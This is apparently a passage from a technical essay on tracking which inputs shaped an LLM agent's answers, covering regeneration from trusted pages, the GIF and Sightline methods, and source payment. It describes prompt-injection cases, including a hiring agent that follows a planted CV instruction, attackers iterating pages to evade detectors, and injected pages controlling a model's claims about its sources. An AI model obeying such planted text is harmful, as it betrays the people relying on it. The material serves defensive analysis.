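Siddiqui and colleagues compared their search with asking the model which documents had influenced its answer, which amounts to using a reliance claim to remove labels. In one test, the models answered 64 questions about the identity numbers and birth dates of invented people. Each context held 14 separately labeled documents, giving 16,384 possible combinations, and sometimes more than one was sufficient. Another test used 40 handwritten conversations with an agent that searched the web, emails or a calendar. In 20 of these, the agent could have answered without the untrusted document.

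| Test | Model | Search | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right combinations of documents | Llama-2, 7B | 85.9% | 1.6% |
| Exactly the right combinations of documents | Llama-2, 70B | 85.9% | 12.7% |
| Untrusted label removed where possible | Llama-2, 7B | 85% | 45% |
| Untrusted label removed where possible | Llama-2, 70B | 95% | 80% |

The regenerated answers in the agent test were slightly closer to the reference answers than the originals were. When the agent needed the untrusted document, leaving it out made the answers much worse, so the search has to detect those cases.

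The search did less well on longer text. A trusted label was possible for 647 questions about pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles, and the search found it for 57% of them with the smaller model and 39% with the larger one. With the smaller model, 23% of the labels the search relaxed belonged to questions that needed the unreliable article. In those cases, regeneration keeps the answer safe, but the answer may be incomplete or wrong.

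The gap would probably be smaller today, because Llama-2 is several generations old and asking the model worked much better with the larger version. The researchers also call their results for asking the model a lower bound, because those results depend on how the question is worded. Their own method needed tuning, since a threshold that was too high or too low made it much less accurate.

A developer who knows from the start that an answer must be trusted doesn't need the search, because the harness can withhold untrusted pages from the first run. Regeneration is useful when nobody knows yet what the answer will be for, which is often the case when agents hand work to strangers.

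### What the selection can leak or distort

The new answer's text comes from A and B, but the decision to use only A and B came from a comparison that included C. Siddiqui and colleagues write that the returned text depends only on documents that the new label permits. This is true once the label is fixed, but the choice of label can depend on documents that it doesn't permit.

The difference matters most for private data. If an agent reads a confidential memo along with some public pages and its answer is labeled public, an outsider learns that the agent could answer without the memo. With two possible labels, this reveals at most one bit per answer. Separate labels for five pages allow 32 combinations, which could reveal up to five bits. Someone who can ask thousands of questions may learn a good deal this way, even though each answer reveals little.

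The guarantee in Costa and colleagues' paper has a similar gap. It covers data that passes directly into a tool call, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. Closing the gap would mean barring the agent from almost every publicly visible tool after it had read something secret. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive, so they leave the gap open, as web browsers and phone security tools do.

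An attacker can also interfere with the selection. If page C fills the context with distracting text, the draft may depend on it so heavily that no trusted set passes, and the answer stays untrusted. The attacker may then have prevented a legitimate withdrawal, though they haven't caused one.

The selection is also biased by design, because it is based on pages' labels rather than their accuracy. Suppose the standards body had quietly dropped the transition period, and only the stranger who posted page C had noticed. Regeneration would put the outdated caveat back and mark the incorrect answer as trusted, because a trusted label only limits who could have affected an answer.

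False information can also acquire a good label when a trusted source repeats it. If the trade association copies the claim from page C onto page B, the model can produce the claim from trusted pages alone. Siddiqui and colleagues present this as a useful way for a trusted source to endorse something, for example when a university's IT department confirms advice from an unknown website, but it works only if the source checks what it repeats.

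### Measuring how information flows through the model

Two papers from 2026 try to work out which labels an answer needs without regenerating it. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, measure the flow in bits. They add a little random noise to the numbers that represent part of the context, and ask how much the model's next word would reveal about the noise. If U is the noise, Y the next word and τ the size of the noise, their main theorem states that

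I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(I + τM) + o(τ)

The left side is the mutual information, a standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. On the right, I is the identity matrix, and the matrix M describes how strongly small changes in that part of the context shift the model's predictions. The last term becomes negligible as the noise shrinks. The proof is computer-checked.

In one example, a hiring agent reads a CV with a planted instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and complies. GIF attributes 82 bits of flow to the planted text, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest of the context.

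The theorem assumes that the model responds smoothly near the given prompt, and it covers only the effect of small changes on one next word. It doesn't limit how different the answer would be if the page were missing or had different content. Štorek and colleagues estimate the quantity by sampling and use it to rank pieces of text. In one design, they pass the top few to another language model that allows or denies the action, and the proof doesn't cover that model's decision. But the ranking is practical, because using a stand-in model with 0.6 billion parameters changed the detection scores by less than one percentage point, even for runs by a model 200 times its size. An outsider could therefore use a stand-in to examine a closed model.

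*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of measurement fails when the model is confident, because the effect of a small change shrinks as confidence rises. If the model gives "2027" a probability of 0.999, the measured sensitivity includes a factor of about 0.001, even if page A is the only reason for that confidence. The paper also constructs a case where the measured influence is almost zero, yet a different input would reverse the output. The theorem behind GIF still holds there, since a tiny change would have no effect, but someone deciding whether to remove a label needs to know the effect of a large change.

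Sightline instead records how much attention the model gives each input as it writes. Xu and colleagues prove that, for small changes in a standard transformer, an input can affect the output only through attention, so an input that gets no attention from later words can have no such effect. But every input gets at least a little attention. They also prove that an input with faint attention can still be decisive, and that strong attention doesn't show that the model used an input. They therefore train a classifier on labelled examples and set its threshold so that it misses no more than a chosen share of the inputs that mattered.

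Sightline was tested on calls to language models from 2,103 groups of related open-source projects, using four open models. With misses at about 1%, it removed between 44% and 66% of the unnecessary labels, at least 1.6 times as many as the best alternative, and took at most 0.2 seconds per call. On recorded AgentDojo runs with a Qwen3-8B agent, it removed half of the unnecessary labels. Under a policy like the one in FIDES, none of the 34 calls that carried out an attack got through.

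This is encouraging, but 34 calls is a small sample. Even if each call had an independent 8% chance of getting through, about one in 17 tests of that size would have no failures.

A more serious limitation is that the 1% is an average that holds only if new calls resemble the ones Xu and colleagues used to set the threshold. An attacker can try different versions of a malicious page until one escapes detection. If each version had a 1% chance of escaping, independently of the others, an attacker who tried 100 versions would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that worked.

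The training examples may also overlook omissions. In them, an input counts as used if the output visibly reflects it, and an answer that merely lacks a caveat contains no visible sign of page C.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that label propagation through language models "remains an open problem", and that for now one can only assume that an output takes the labels of all its inputs. It suggests measuring how much information flows, changing the inputs to see how the output changes, or tracing the computation inside the model. The results above support this conclusion. GIF's guarantee covers only small changes, and Sightline's holds only on average over ordinary calls. Regeneration avoids the problem by keeping the conservative assumption that the output takes every input label, but applying it to a smaller set of pages.

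### "I did not use this page"

A much simpler solution would be for the first agent's model to state that it did not use page C. The harness should keep the untrusted label anyway, because the label exists in case page C has taken control of the model, and a page that controls the model can also control what it states. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component, whose good behaviour can reduce the burden on other defences but can't replace them.

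An honest model can also be wrong about what shaped its answer. In Siddiqui and colleagues' agent test, which involved no attack, relying on the larger model's own account removed the untrusted label 18 times, and in two of those cases the answer needed the untrusted document.

The harness can still treat the statement as a suggestion. It can remove page C from the context, along with anything the agent fetched or wrote after reading it, and run the model once more. The answer will stay much the same if the model was right and change if it was wrong, but its trusted label will be correct in either case. A reliance claim should therefore never shorten the list of inputs used for a security decision, though it can help the harness choose what to leave out of the next run.

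### Finding outputs that a withdrawn page affected

A company that learns that page C is wrong also needs a nearly complete list, even without an attacker, because any affected answer it misses stays in use. In the earlier example, 40 of the company's 1,000 answers came from runs that had read page C. Suppose the page influenced 10 of them. Suppose also that the agents name 55% of influential pages and 23% of the others, which were GPT-5.5's rates for users' suggestions in Zhou and colleagues' test.

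| | Page C influenced the answer | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent names page C | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Agent does not name it | 4.5 | 23.1 |

If the company checks only the answers whose agents name page C, it expects to check about 12 instead of 40 and to leave four or five bad answers in use. About one in six of the skipped answers is bad, so skipping them makes sense only if a check costs more than a sixth of the harm from a bad answer. If a check costs $2 and a bad answer costs $500, the company should check any answer with more than a 0.4% chance of being affected. It can use the agents' claims to check the likeliest cases first, but it shouldn't use them to remove any answer from the list. It can remove an answer that the model regenerated from A and B alone, because page C was never in the context for that answer.

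Suppose instead that the standards body withdraws page A because its date is wrong, and page B had copied the date. Leave-one-out is then a poor test, because when either page is removed, the agent can still get the date from the other. When Xu and colleagues added two extra copies of a text to the context, leave-one-out's score for telling the original text from an irrelevant one fell from 93–97% to 54–69%, where 50% is chance.

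Even a complete log has no entry for page A if the agent read only page B and got the wrong date there, so the company would have to search the stored pages for that date as well as for the withdrawn page's address.

### Checking a single claim

A short list is usually best for an agent that only needs to confirm the date. It opens page A, finds 1 March 2027 and stops. The list can omit page B because one authoritative page is enough. If the model lists page D by mistake, the agent loses little time before trying another page. A reliance claim can therefore safely shorten the list, provided that the receiver reads the page instead of taking the claim as proof.

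The exception is a claim that something does not exist. If page A doesn't mention a transition period, there may still be one. To check whether the answer has left something out, the receiver needs the full list of inputs, and preferably a search of its own.

### Paying the sources

Payment differs from the other decisions because an extra entry in the record reduces what other publishers receive. Suppose an operator has 100 cents to divide among the publishers of the five pages. Under the invented figures used earlier, their shares differ greatly depending on the rule.

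| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all pages returned | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Pages the model cited | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values for the date | 49 | 51 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reruns in which the answer changed | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Paying by the log alone would send 40 cents to two pages that contributed nothing, while paying by the reruns would send all the money to page C, which made the answer worse. Even a complete list of influential pages wouldn't be enough to decide who deserves the money, because someone would still have to judge whether each page's influence was good.

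Regeneration has a drawback here that it doesn't have for security. Siddiqui and colleagues give an example in which a question can be answered from either documents A, B and C or documents A and D, and they leave the choice to the application. An operator that pays for each source would have a reason to always pick the cheapest sufficient set.

A reliance claim can shorten the list used for payment if the contract pays for citations, because both sides can count them, but it is a poor substitute if the contract pays for influence. Random mistakes matter less for payment than for security, since a publisher that loses a few cents on some answers may gain them back on others. Systematic mistakes don't cancel out, and publishers have a reason to create them. In the *CITECHOICE* experiment, headings and lists alone gained a page half a citation per answer, which suggests that publishers might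 start with formatting.
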